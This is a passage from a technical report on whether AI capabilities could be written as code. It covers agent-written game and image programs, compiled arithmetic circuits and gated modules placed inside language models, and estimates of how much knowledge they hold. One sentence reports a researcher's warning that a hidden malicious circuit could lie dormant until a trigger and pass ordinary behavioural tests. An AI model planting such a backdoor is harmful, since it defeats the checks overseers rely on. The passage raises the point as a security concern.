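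It also warns that machine-written code can be readable and still badly organised. Voyager, a system in which GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing and reusing short functions, began with sensible ones such as "craftChest". It later produced "mineFiveCoalOresV2", which suggests it was writing a new function for each variation instead of one function that takes the quantity as an input.

### Written models of the world

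People have already written some very large models of the world. In an online discussion of whether such models can be both useful and understandable, one participant gave as examples the Unity game engine, the RenderMan renderer and GLEAMviz, which simulates the spread of epidemics. Perhaps no single person understands the whole of any of these programs, but teams can build, read and correct them.

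They show that size alone doesn't rule out written models. Their specifications, though, come from a science that already has equations. In the simplest textbook model of an epidemic, the number of new infections per day is

β × S × I / N

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I the number infected, N the population and β a measure of how easily the disease spreads. With 990 susceptible people, 10 infected, a population of 1,000 and a β of 0.3, the model gives about three new infections. People can write the equation from an understanding of contagion, but they have to estimate β from data.

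A game engine likewise has rules for how a chair falls and how light bounces off it, but an artist has to model the chair. Those rules don't help a program find chairs in a photograph. Segerie and Gédéon themselves expect to need a trained network to simulate the world for their robots, because they think a complete simulator would be too hard to write in plain code.

### A node labelled "dog"

Even if someone wrote the knowledge down, it might be harder to understand than it looked. John Wentworth makes this argument in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, using a small diagram of causes. The season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand, but a program using it would behave identically if random strings replaced the names. The same structure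 could also describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which both affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

Wentworth takes understanding a system to mean knowing how its internal parts correspond to things in the world. A label doesn't establish this correspondence, so checking that a node labelled "tree" tracks trees is as hard as checking what a neuron tracks.

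The same test works for a node labelled "dog". Suppose an agent writes this deliberately crude image program:

```
fur   = share of pixels with fine texture
snout = share of dark pixels near the centre
dog   = fur > 0.5 and snout > 0.1
```

If someone renamed the three variables to g1, g2 and g3, the program would behave the same, but a reader would no longer guess that it was about dogs. A black shoe on a shaggy rug could pass the test, and a smooth-haired white dog could fail it. To find out whether g3 detects dogs, someone would have to run the program on labelled photographs, as they would for a neuron.

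Renaming matters less for the token-counting program in the first section. Its definition consists entirely of exact comparisons, so a reader could still work out that it counts matches. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest for knowledge-heavy capabilities, where a definition ends in rough measurements that may not correspond to what the name refers to.

The written program still has an advantage over a neuron, because a reader can see what g1 measures and predict the mistake with the rug. One commenter made a similar point about size, saying that a model with 5 unlabelled numbers is easier to understand than one with 5,000, but that nobody could understand a model with a trillion numbers or one with a quadrillion. Wentworth extended the argument to large programs written by people, in which many bugs arise because a variable no longer matches its name.

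One experiment supports both sides. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had a language model write many short functions, each measuring something about the input. A standard algorithm then used those measurements to fit decision trees, which are branching series of yes-or-no tests, to labelled data. When they tried this on photographs of land birds and water birds, the resulting classifier was right about all the land birds shown on land, but only 84% of the land birds shown on water.

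One function was described as a "bird color cue", but it only measured how much of the centre of the picture was reddish, and the classifier did not use it. The label "bird" was misleading, as Wentworth would expect. But because the functions were short and readable, Poesia and Sampaio quickly found that the classifier was relying on the background. For the first misclassified land bird they examined, two of the three most influential functions had descriptions that mentioned vegetation.

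### Where the specification would come from

Cheap AI labour clearly removes much of the cost of writing rules, and it may also remove much of the cost of maintaining them. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Jiayi Weng, 2026) describes how, in large rule systems, including expert systems, a new rule would fix one case and break another, until nobody dared to delete anything. A coding agent can rerun every old test after each change and rewrite the rules when they become tangled. *RuleChef* (2026) describes a system that applies this to text. A language model proposes rules, and the system keeps a change only if it improves results on examples that were set aside.

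This is a good answer to the problem of rules that interfere with one another. But the tests have to contain the right answers, and extra labour doesn't produce those. The answers can come from a game's score, from examples that people have labelled, or from another model. The constructability proposal's reply to a commenter who questioned what was new in it describes a possible way to write a Go program. The knowledge of Go would come from the trained network KataGo, which would identify the losing move and a better one. One language model would then explain the better move, and another would turn the explanation into code.

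Whether examples are enough to recover a program depends on the task. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025), language models proposed programs that might have produced a set of examples. GPT-5 with tools reached 100% accuracy on 10 of 13 tasks, while most conventionally trained models stayed near chance on the algorithmic ones. On a task based on SHA, GPT-5 scored 50.1%, no better than guessing. SHA has a short, public specification, and people have written it into a transformer by hand, but its outputs look random, so examples give almost no clue to the rule.

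The most striking results for agents that write ordinary rules come from Weng, who asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to write programs that play games without training any network. In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks, Codex wrote code to locate the ball and predict where it would land. An early version got stuck at 387 points because the ball had settled into a loop that hit no new bricks. Codex found the loop by watching a replay and added a rule that moved the paddle's target slightly whenever the score had stalled, which raised the score to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and adjustments for the end of the game raised it to 864, the maximum.

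Codex later replaced the code that read positions from the game's memory with code that found the ball in the picture by its colour, and again reached 864. This is an unusually easy kind of perception. The game's programmers gave the ball fixed colours, so a short rule about pixels can specify how it looks, but no such rule exists for dogs.

*Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that readable programs performed about as well on two standard control tasks as neural networks trained with PPO, a common method that learns from reward. Medical images are a harder test. *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents labelled scans and asked them to write programs that outline organs, tumours and other structures. In one condition, the agents could not use neural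 networks.

| Task and measure | Best without a neural network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 57 Atari games, median score after about 10 million steps (human = 1) | 0.81 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Handwritten digits, accuracy | 96.9% | 98.8% |
| Small pictures of clothing, accuracy | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Chess, share of moves matching Stockfish | 33.5% | 58.5% |
| Flat medical images, overlap with the correct outline (0 to 1) | 0.494 | 0.605 |
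| Three-dimensional medical scans, same measure | 0.685 | 0.779 |

The Atari figures come from Weng, the medical ones from Cao and colleagues, and the rest from Poesia and Sampaio. The gaps are smaller than the case for learning would lead one to expect, but several of the comparisons make the written programs look better than they are. Decision trees working from raw pixels got 95.6% on the digits and 88.3% on the clothing, so the written functions added only 1.3 and 0.2 percentage points. In chess, Poesia and Sampaio's system beat a transformer trained on 250 times as many positions, 33.5% to 30.3%. But it gained almost nothing from more data, while the transformer reached 58.5% with ten times more. They also note that each of their functions starts from the raw input and can't build on the others, whereas the layers of a deep network build on one another.

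When Cao and colleagues let the agents train their own networks, with the option of still writing rules, overlap on flat images rose in all 22 matched comparisons, and the best programs did almost as well as the specialist system.

Their experiment also shows how much the agents depended on feedback about the right answer. On new images, the agents inspected their own outlines and tried to improve them. They believed that 91% of the outlines they changed had got better, when only 50% had. They repaired 30% of failed outlines without a score, and 85% when the researchers scored each attempt against the correct outline without showing them that outline. The agents had enough skill and time in both conditions, but without the score they lacked a reliable way to tell whether a change was right, which a specification would have given them.

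The evidence on language is weaker. Poesia and Sampaio's system detected AI-written text almost as well as the best trained detector, scoring 98.8 against 99.0 on a standard measure. But two of its three most important functions measured the share of curly quotation marks and the amount of text in brackets, so it could succeed without analyzing what any sentence meant.

*LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) describes a case closer to language itself, in which language models wrote a Python program that turns structured facts, such as a person's name and birthplace, into sentences. The program was often competitive with trained networks and invented fewer facts, though the networks wrote more fluently. Its code contains real knowledge of English, but the input already states the meaning, so the program never has to do the harder job of working out what a sentence means.

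Weng thinks the method is limited by what code can express, especially in complex perception, and can't imagine, given current knowledge, an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python without a neural network. For robots, Weng proposes using small trained networks for perception and written rules for safety limits, tests and recovery from local failures.

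## The case for compiled modules inside trained models

Jiayi Weng's plan for robots keeps trained networks and written rules as separate programs. Under a stronger hybrid view, both are parts of one network. People or AI agents write whatever can be stated exactly, and this becomes a module in a host model that learns the rest by gradient descent.

With a compiled module, a network doesn't have to rediscover a known algorithm from examples. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Augmenting Language Models With Composable Differentiable Libraries* that a language model trained on maths problems has to learn some sort of calculator in its weights, and that gradient descent often finds statistical shortcuts instead. People already know how to add, so they could write the method directly into the network.

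### How the host and the module connect

Suppose a stadium printed 364,425 tickets and has 216,582 left, and someone asks a language model how many it sold. Before a subtraction module can help, some part of the network has to find the two numbers, put them in the right order and identify subtraction as the operation needed. Afterwards, the module has to return the answer, 147,843, in a form that the language model can use to continue its response. Whoever writes the module can prove that it subtracts correctly, but that proof doesn't cover the other steps.

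Saldyt and Kambhampati attached a small computer with a library of compiled programs to the last layer of LLaMA 3.2, a language model from Meta. They call getting the right inputs to the right program the "parsing/selection problem", and they left it to training. LLaMA assigns a probability to each program it might run and each input it might pass.

Their calculator is a lookup table. To multiply 2 by 4 in a table for the numbers 0 to 4, the host passes 2 as the list 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which picks out the row 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. It passes 4 as 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, which picks out the last entry of that row, 8. If the host instead put 90% on 2 and 10% on 3, the result would be 90% on 8 and 10% on 12. When the right answer is 8, gradient descent can therefore work backwards through the table and shift probability from 3 to 2, so the training data needs to contain only answers, not labels for which numbers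 to pass.

The host learned to use a calculator perfectly for numbers below 128 within nine passes through the training data. For sorting, Saldyt and Kambhampati compiled a correct algorithm and kept it fixed, but the whole system sorted only 36.5% of 8-letter strings and 33.4% of 12-letter strings. They mainly attribute the errors to how the host receives text. A token often covers several letters, so the host has to identify each letter before passing it to the algorithm. The algorithm also needs hundreds of steps, which amplify small numerical errors.

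In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) used Tracr to compile programs for addition, counting and a kind of bracket matching. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, without adding a separate module, so that part of its residual stream reproduced the compiled program's variables, layer by layer. Adding noise to that part hurt accuracy much more than adding noise elsewhere, which is good evidence that the model was using those variables.

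But the transfer did not fully preserve the algorithm. On problems like those in training, accuracy was between 95.0% and 99.9%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. On strings three times longer, the model matched brackets correctly 98.5% of the time, compared with 88.6% for ordinary fine-tuning, but it counted correctly only 2.8% of the time. It got 0.9% of four-digit sums right. Gradient descent set the final weights, so the component was trained, with a written program as its teacher.

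*Mastering Symbolic Operations* (Yixuan Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses a fixed rule to choose whether each new token comes from the language model or a compiled network. The language model gives every token a score between 0 and 1, while a compiled network gives its chosen token a score of 1 and all others 0. The system picks the token with the highest score, so an active compiled network always overrules the language model. In the stadium example, which uses the paper's numbers, the language model alone might answer 148,843, and the subtraction network corrects this to 147,843.

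No part of this switch is learned. Vergara-Browne and Soto object that if people must write the rules for when a module takes over, it is unclear what advantage the module has over running ordinary code.

Weng and colleagues also had a language model write their modules for parity, copying and reversing text. It generated 20 Tracr programs for each task, and they kept those that gave the right output on a set of examples.

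A fourth approach uses one module that can run programs, instead of compiling a new module for each task. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes how the company Percepta built an interpreter into a transformer's weights. The transformer receives a C program as tokens and executes it for millions of steps in seconds. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues) had already shown how to write a simple general computer into the weights of a transformer that runs in a loop.

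Speed was the obstacle, because an interpreter constantly looks up stored values, and ordinary attention compares each lookup with every earlier position. @austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, explains that Percepta's attention heads use only two numbers per position and place memory addresses along a parabola. One way to do this is to store address i as the pair (2i, −i²) and look up address j with the pair (j, 1). The attention score is then

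2ij − i² = j² − (i − j)²

which is highest when i equals j. A lookup of address 3 gives scores of 8, 9 and 8 for addresses 2, 3 and 4. Because the points lie on a smooth curve, a search can discard about half of them at each step, so it needs roughly 20 steps to find one address among a million.

Percepta's interpreter can run any algorithm written in C, but it does not solve the parsing problem. In the stadium example, something still has to read the question and write the program.

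### Arithmetic circuits in a wider stream

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added arithmetic circuits to two general language models, IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B, without training. The circuits add, subtract and multiply whole numbers of up to six digits. The host model handles products too large for the circuits.

Both hosts have a residual stream of 2,560 numbers, and each host's own activity spreads over all of them. When Sah cleared some room in Granite's stream, the circuit still got 97.5% of the arithmetic right, but Granite's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 14 to 1,743.

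Sah therefore lengthened the stream by 1,140 numbers in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen. The circuit's weights use only these new numbers, which the host's weights do not use. Each digit token starts with extra entries that encode its digit for the circuit. At the output, the circuit raises the scores of the tokens that spell the answer.

The two halves still affect each other through normalisation. Before each attention or MLP step, these models divide every number in the stream by the stream's typical size:

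normalised h = h / √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_D²) / D)

D is the length of the stream. Adding numbers close to zero hardly changes the sum of squares, but it raises D from 2,560 to 3,700 in Granite, so every number the host reads is about 1.2 times too large (√(3,700 / 2,560)). Sah cancels this by multiplying the host's normalisation weights by about 0.83 (√(2,560 / 3,700)). Without the correction, accuracy on a test of school science questions fell from 76.7% to 57.5% in Granite and from 92.7% to 38.5% in Qwen.

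Normalisation also rescales the circuit's own values, by a factor that can vary more than 250-fold between tokens and layers. This would break the threshold construction, since a count of 7 might become 0.7 and fail a test for being at least 5. The circuit therefore carries a constant 1 next to the count. If the 7 becomes 0.7, the 1 becomes 0.1, and dividing 0.7 by 0.1 still gives 7.

Neurons can't divide directly, but in these models each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, after passing one of them through the function SiLU(s) = s / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Sah uses a row of such neurons, each set to a scale about 1.7 times larger than the last, to approximate the identity

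(12/π²) ∫ SiLU(−eᵘr) × (−eᵘv) du = v / r

where v is the value, r is the constant after rescaling, and u runs over all scales. Making v and r both ten times larger only moves the pattern further along the row, so the total stays the same. With neurons at a single scale, accuracy dropped to 8.3% in Granite and 20.0% in Qwen.

Sah compared the circuits with LoRA, a common method that trains a small adapter while leaving the original weights unchanged. The adapters trained on 12,800 arithmetic examples. The table gives accuracy on new problems with numbers of one to six digits.

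| Version | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| Trained adapter (LoRA) | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| Written circuit | 96.7% | 99.7% |

The circuits work, but the adapters they were compared with were a weak baseline. Training the adapters made Qwen worse at arithmetic, so a better training recipe would probably narrow the gap.

The wider stream requires larger weight tables. Storing them in full would nearly double Granite from 3.66 to 7.23 billion weights, and almost all of the added weights would be zeros. Sah avoids this by storing the circuit separately, as 1.33 million nonzero weights.

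### When the host misreads a right answer

Sah's first circuit for Granite calculated correctly but made the model worse at maths. Granite solved 41 of 60 school word problems before Sah added the circuit and 22 afterwards. The circuit's arithmetic was right in 18 of the 19 problems that Granite no longer solved.

The problem was the format of the circuit's answers. Granite's tokeniser normally groups up to three digits into one token, but the circuit produced one token per digit. Granite had rarely processed whole numbers in that form. After the circuit correctly produced 1,245 as four tokens, Granite copied it as "1.2.4.5", and after a correct 1,250, it wrote "Wait, that's wrong".

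To find the cause, Sah gave the unmodified Granite the same text with the same unusual tokens, and it made the same mistakes. After Sah rebuilt the circuit to write digits in Granite's usual groups, Granite solved 42 of the 60 problems.

This experiment is the clearest illustration of why a proof about the module isn't enough. The circuit met its specification of arithmetic, but the specification left out which spellings of a number the host had learned to read. Someone could find and write down those spellings, because there are few ways to split digits. A module that returned something less tidy, such as the meaning of a sentence, would need a much larger specification of how the host should interpret its output.

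### Gates that stay at zero

*Don't Train It, Write It*, by Santiago Rivadeneira Quintero, adds new attention heads and neurons to the host's existing layers without changing the stream's length. An AI coding agent, Claude Code, designed these components. The hosts were small models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-3-1B-it.

Each group of new heads or neurons has a gate, a number that multiplies the group's output before the layer adds it to the stream. If x is the list of numbers entering a step of the network, the modified step gives

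x + host(x) + gate(x) × module(x)

When the gate is zero, the last term disappears and the step gives exactly the same output as in the unmodified model. The next step then receives the same input, and if all later gates are also zero, the final prediction is unchanged.

The zero has to be exact, since even a tiny remainder could change a close choice between two tokens. The agent therefore built gates from functions such as relu, which turns every negative number into exactly zero. A simplified gate could be relu(s − 3), where s counts how many of four expected words appear in their expected places. The gate equals 1 when all four do and 0 otherwise.

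As this reasoning predicts, the modules did not affect the model's results on unrelated text. Rivadeneira Quintero put several modules into one model and ran it on about a million tokens from Wikipedia articles. Its predictions were identical to those of the unmodified model at the same numerical precision. The two models also gave the same answer to each of 15,845 questions from five other tests.

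### How the agent wrote the modules

The agent could study the host's weights freely, but it could call the model only 50 times per session, with up to 512 prompts per call. It could ask for its score on a validation set, but it never saw the questions in that set or in the test set.

In one session's addition module, a head first checks that the word "Reply" appears a fixed distance back, as it does in the prompt "What is a + b? Reply with only the final number." Other heads measure how long the numbers are and fetch the two digits in the current column. Later layers work out the carry, and the last one raises the score of the digit equal to the remainder when the sum of the two digits and the carry is divided by 10.

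For multiplication and two of the reasoning tasks, the agent worked from a manual that recorded designs from earlier sessions. For two other tasks, the manual specified only what the module had to compute, and the agent designed the circuit itself. The rules banned fitting weights to the answers of task examples, and an audit found no violations. In 21 of 55 sessions, though, the agent used small numerical searches to set some constants, such as the strength of a position signal.

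For multiplication, the agent could run the model on numbers of up to 6 digits. All ten modules, five in each host, then scored 100% on hidden problems with 13- to 20-digit numbers. LoRA adapters trained on short examples with a comparable budget scored 0.5% and 0.4%. As with bracket matching and parity, only the written algorithm carried over to longer inputs.

Rivadeneira Quintero also tested six subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which has 24 reasoning subtasks in the version used. Three involve tracking three, five or seven objects as people swap them. The other three require determining whether a person is lying, whether a walk ends where it began, and whether an expression such as "not (True and False)" is true.

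The lying puzzles are easier than they look, because the rule in the manual removes the need to follow the story. The last person tells the truth exactly when the number of statements about lying is even. For example, suppose Kim lies, Lee says Kim lies, and Mo says Lee tells the truth. Two of these statements are about lying, so Mo is truthful.

With modules for all six subtasks, the Qwen model's score rose from 19.95 to 41.05, on a scale where guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from the same family nearly five times its size, scored at most 35.01. Gemma's score rose from 10.25 to 32.86.

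The comparison with the larger sibling can mislead because the score is an average over 24 subtasks, and six perfect ones contribute 25 points (600 / 24) by themselves. Scores on the other 18 did not change. As Rivadeneira Quintero acknowledges, the small model became nearly perfect at six specific puzzles but no better at reasoning in general.

### Where the modules fail

The modules recognise a prompt's format, and changes to that format can break them. An early module for tracking swapped objects was exact on its own examples and stayed exact when the names and objects changed. But when the sentence structure changed, its accuracy with three objects fell to 31%, below the unmodified host's 37%.

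Before the official sessions, the agents learned from the manual that sentence structure would vary. Of the 35 modules for the reasoning subtasks, 29 then kept a perfect score on the reworded test, and the lowest score was 76.8%. Gemma's combined model scored 78.3% on reworded questions about walks. It scored 100% when the walker always faced forward but 57.7% when the walker turned, where guessing would score about 50%.

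The adapters did worse on this test. In Qwen, LoRA matched the module on lying puzzles in the original format, at 99.9%, but fell to 55.8% on the reworded ones, where the module scored 100%. So trained weights can depend on format too, not only written ones. But the rewording followed patterns that the agents knew about in advance, and no one has tested the modules on wording that people chose freely.

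Other failures came from the engineering:

- Five of the 50 sessions for multiplication and the reasoning tasks reached a 12-hour limit without producing a module.
- Four of the 45 finished modules affected unrelated tasks. One changed the host's most likely next token 44 times in every 10,000.
- In Gemma, no multiplication module could share a model with the tracking module without one of them disturbing the other.
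- The addition modules follow a carry through only 5 to 8 columns whose digits add up to 9. In 44,444,445 + 55,555,555, the carry passes through seven such columns, so some of the modules could get it wrong. Random test numbers rarely contain such runs.

The last of these matters most for the claim that written components are exact. The general method of addition is correct for every pair of numbers, but the agent wrote an approximation that happened to pass every test. A person reading the design can at least find the limit and construct a sum that exceeds it.

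### What the modules do and what the host supplies

These modules cover a fairly wide range of tasks. The table lists the modules that researchers have compiled or written for use with a trained model, along with Percepta's interpreter.

| Task | Exact rule | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, subtracting, multiplying | School methods, digit by digit | Turning a question into a sum |
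| Sorting, copying or reversing text | Move each letter to a calculated place | Splitting tokens into letters |
| Counting, parity, matching brackets | Keep a running total | Deciding what to count |
| True-or-false expressions | Fixed order for "not", "and", "or" | Translating a claim into an expression |
| Running C programs | The rules of the language | Writing the program |
| Following swapped objects | Apply each swap in turn | Recognising a swap in free wording |
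| Lying puzzles | Check whether the number of lies is even | Recognising that a statement is about lying |
| Walks that return to the start | Add up the moves, allowing for turns | Recognising moves in free wording |

All of these tasks are precisely defined. The last three resemble language tasks because they are written as short stories, but their fixed template removes nearly everything that makes stories hard to understand. If each swap has the form "Claire and Bob swap books", a module only needs to find two names. A real account might say that Claire offered Bob her book for his and he thought about it until the bell rang. Telling whether they swapped requires knowing what people usually mean by such a sentence, and none of these modules contains that knowledge.

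The host contributes more than the table shows. Even in the template tasks, the agent relied on what the host had learned in training. To identify the digit or name at a given position, it averaged the host's internal activity over sample texts and looked for the pattern that marked each one. Sah's circuits depend less on the host because they read digits from their own entries, but they can also do less, responding only to plain equations that the host has already written out, without dollar signs or decimals.

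Only one module has broader knowledge of language, the story generator that Chawla and Dhiman copied into another model, and its knowledge came from training. The experiments so far therefore support the hybrid view as its proponents state it. They show that people and AI agents can write exact procedures into trained models and that these procedures can work there, but they don't extend the approach from crisp tasks to knowledge-heavy ones.

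The same boundary applies to the connection between host and module. A fixed trigger can be exact because it accepts only a few formats, but recognising the same request in any wording would itself be knowledge-heavy. Researchers who wanted a more flexible connection, such as Saldyt and Kambhampati, trained it and lost the guarantee of a right answer.

### Would an external calculator do the same job?

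Language models can already call a calculator or run Python code outside the network, so there may be little point in building the same calculator out of neurons.

The objection is strong on accuracy. Sah tested a simple program that spots arithmetic in the text and sends it to Python. The program scored 100% on 1,200 problems, while the circuit in Granite scored 97.1% and the one in Qwen 99.5%. It also added no weights to the model. Saldyt and Kambhampati themselves suggest that once a host model has learned to use a compiled calculator, developers could replace it with a conventional one.

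Weng and colleagues did find an advantage for modules inside the network over a method in which the language model writes a Python program and an interpreter runs it. They tested both on word problems with large numbers, and the table gives the average share solved by three language models.

| Problems | Step-by-step reasoning | External Python | Compiled modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 18.8% | 20.8% | 21.2% |
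| Subtraction | 12.0% | 14.1% | 15.6% |
| Both | 9.3% | 14.8% | 22.2% |

Only the last row shows a sizeable difference, and the individual scores used to calculate it are all multiples of one eighteenth, so the test probably had 18 problems. The language models were also old and wrote poor code. A model that can write good Python would have much less to gain.

The low scores in every column are more informative. With exact addition built in, the largest Llama model solved 43.8% of the addition problems, the same as without it. Its remaining mistakes were not in the addition and most likely came from misunderstanding the problems.

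Perfect arithmetic also helped only a little in two other experiments, whether it was outside the model or inside it, because reading the question is the harder part. Rivadeneira Quintero gave the Qwen model a perfect external calculator on a similar test. Its score rose from 23.5% to 28.25% when the calculator handled addition and subtraction, and to 32.0% when it handled all four operations. Sah's circuits raised scores on 1,319 school word problems from 73.2% to 74.2% in Granite and from 75.6% to 76.4% in Qwen.

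A comparison on the reasoning puzzles would have been a better test of the objection. Rivadeneira Quintero planned to run an exact solver as an external program alongside the modules, but did not do so.

There are still some reasons to put a module inside the model. Sah mentions settings where operators don't want a model to run code, because code execution gives attackers another way in. An internal module also doesn't interrupt the model while it writes. And if gradient descent can pass through the module, as in Saldyt and Kambhampati's system, the host model can learn to use it from answers alone. Vergara-Browne and Soto suggest a research use: researchers could use a model with a known algorithm inside to test methods for finding algorithms in trained networks.

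For anyone who wants AI systems to be designed objects, though, the external calculator is also a hand-specified component, and it is usually easier to check because each call leaves a record of the inputs and the result, while an internal module leaves only the answer. Sah warns that a malicious circuit could also go unnoticed, because a module that does nothing until it meets its trigger would pass ordinary tests of the model's behaviour. Finding it would require inspecting the weights.

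The objection would be much weaker if someone wrote a module for a knowledge-heavy task. A model needs a calculator only now and then, so it can stop and call one, but it uses the meanings of words at nearly every token, and later layers build on those meanings. An external program for word senses would have to run constantly and produce output that the rest of the network could use, so it would make more sense to write it into the weights. No one has built such a module, and how hard that would be depends first on how much it would have to contain.

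## How much knowledge would have to be written down

Segerie and Gédéon guessed that the concepts one person knows would fill about 100 million lines of code. If the real figure were thousands of times larger, there would be too much knowledge for anyone to write down, even if people could state every piece of it. If the figure is about that size or smaller, the main obstacle is that people can't state the knowledge, and more writers would not help with that.

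Researchers measure the amount of knowledge in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely possibilities, so picking one of eight takes three bits and picking one of 1,024 takes ten.

### What a speaker of English has learned

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates how much an English-speaking adult has learned about the language. For each kind of knowledge, it compares the number of possibilities open to a learner before and after learning. Its best guess is about 12.5 million bits.

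| Knowledge | Low (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High (bits) | Basis of the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 | 50 sounds, 15 bits each |
| Word forms | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 | 40,000 words and idioms, 10 bits each |
| Word meanings | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 | 40,000 meanings, 300 bits each |
| Word frequency | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | 40,000 words, 2 bits each |
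| Syntax | 134 | 697 | 1,394 | Structure of 111 textbook sentences |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 | |

Word meanings make up 96% of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi treated each meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions, each an independent way in which meanings can differ. Using distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of related words, they calculated that learning a meaning takes between half a bit and two bits per dimension, and settled on one bit. Their low figure assumes instead that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept.

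The figure for syntax is only 697 bits, equivalent to fewer than 90 characters of plain text. It is the total information needed to choose the right grouping of words in each of 111 sentences, which were selected to cover the main structures of English. A three-word sentence can group its words in two ways, as in "Bill [met John]" and "[Jill's sister] cried", so choosing the right one takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so choosing one takes 14 bits.

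The 1,700-page English grammar mentioned earlier covers much more than grouping, but the contrast with 697 bits still shows that an estimate in bits can be a poor guide to the length of a written account. Those bits identify the right groupings in a list of possible ones, but they don't include a method for finding the grouping of a new sentence.

The same problem affects the much larger figure for meanings. Three hundred bits specify the position of "accordion" only for someone who already has the space and knows what each dimension stands for. Anyone writing a component would have to specify the dimensions, which Mollica and Piantadosi didn't need to do to count the bits. They also point out that nobody has a viable account of how people represent and learn word meanings.

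Their estimate of 12.5 million bits excludes several kinds of knowledge, including which words tend to occur together and what people mean beyond their literal words. Norvig's example of "the big game" is among the knowledge excluded. If Norvig is right that a speaker knows billions of such facts, storing them would take at least 80 times as many bits as the whole estimate, even at one bit each. The estimate is therefore closer to a minimum than to a full count.

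### What a trained model can hold

With trained models, researchers can control exactly what there is to learn. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify, and a university chosen from 300, which takes about 8. The city where someone worked added no information, because the employer determined it. A typical biography had more than 300 characters, but its six facts carried only about 47 bits.

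Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the minimum number of bits each trained model must have stored to recall the biographies as accurately as it did. Models across a wide range of sizes and shapes reached about 2 bits per weight, provided that training presented each fact 1,000 times.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight, for small models trained on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits and no patterns. The researchers kept adding strings until the total amount memorised stopped rising. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a much lower figure, about 0.78 bits per weight, for a model memorising random labels,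 so the number depends on the task and the training. Two bits is the most relevant figure for this report because it comes from facts written in English.

### From bits to person-years

Converting these estimates to bytes gives a rough measure of how much would have to be written. A small conversational model, such as the one into which Chawla and Dhiman compiled their story generator, needs about a billion weights. At 2 bits per weight, its capacity is 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes. The human estimate comes to about 1.56 megabytes.

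The next step assumes that one written line contains 10 bits, which is reasonable for a simple fact. A person's university took about 8 bits in the invented biographies, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) puts the founding year of an institution at about 9. The next step also assumes a writing speed of one line a minute, at which a person would write 100,000 lines in a working year of 1,667 hours. The table includes a slower rate to allow for research and checking.

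| | One person's English | Model with a billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 12.5 million | 2 billion |
| Megabytes | 1.56 | 250 |
| Lines, at 10 bits each | 1.25 million | 200 million |
| Person-years, at one line a minute | 12.5 | 2,000 |
| Person-years, at one line every ten minutes | 125 | 20,000 |

Using AI to write the lines would be far cheaper. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) report that an AI model wrote 4,288 facts in a run that cost $29, or about 0.7 cents per fact. At that price, the 200 million lines would cost about $1.4 million.

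The figure for a person's English looks too low. It allows just 30 lines per word, which hardly seems enough to determine when "bank" means the side of a river. But even 3,000 lines per word would total 120 million lines, close to Segerie and Gédéon's guess. Writing them would take 1,200 person-years at the faster rate, which a large organisation could afford.

People have also written more than this already. Allen-Zhu and Li counted 4.5 billion words in English Wikipedia in early 2024, enough for 450 million lines of ten words each. They estimate that Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion weights could hold.

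Size is a serious obstacle for human writers only with the largest models. A trillion weights would take 2 million person-years to write, although an AI writer at 0.7 cents per line would still cost only about $1.4 billion. For a small model, the calculation counts against the claim that the knowledge is too large to write. It does not address the other claim, because it assumes that a writer can state every line and that each line stays correct when combined with the others.

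### Why capacity is only an upper bound

A model's capacity limits how much useful knowledge it can contain, but it may contain much less. The models that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings, for example, were filled to capacity but contained no useful knowledge.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text first memorise details of individual passages. When they run out of room, they start replacing those details with patterns that also apply to new text. A model then retains less about particular passages as it gets better at predicting unfamiliar ones, so the number of bits it has memorised does not measure how well it handles language.

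One model with 8 billion weights was trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the size of its training text. Most of the text must have survived only as general patterns, if at all.

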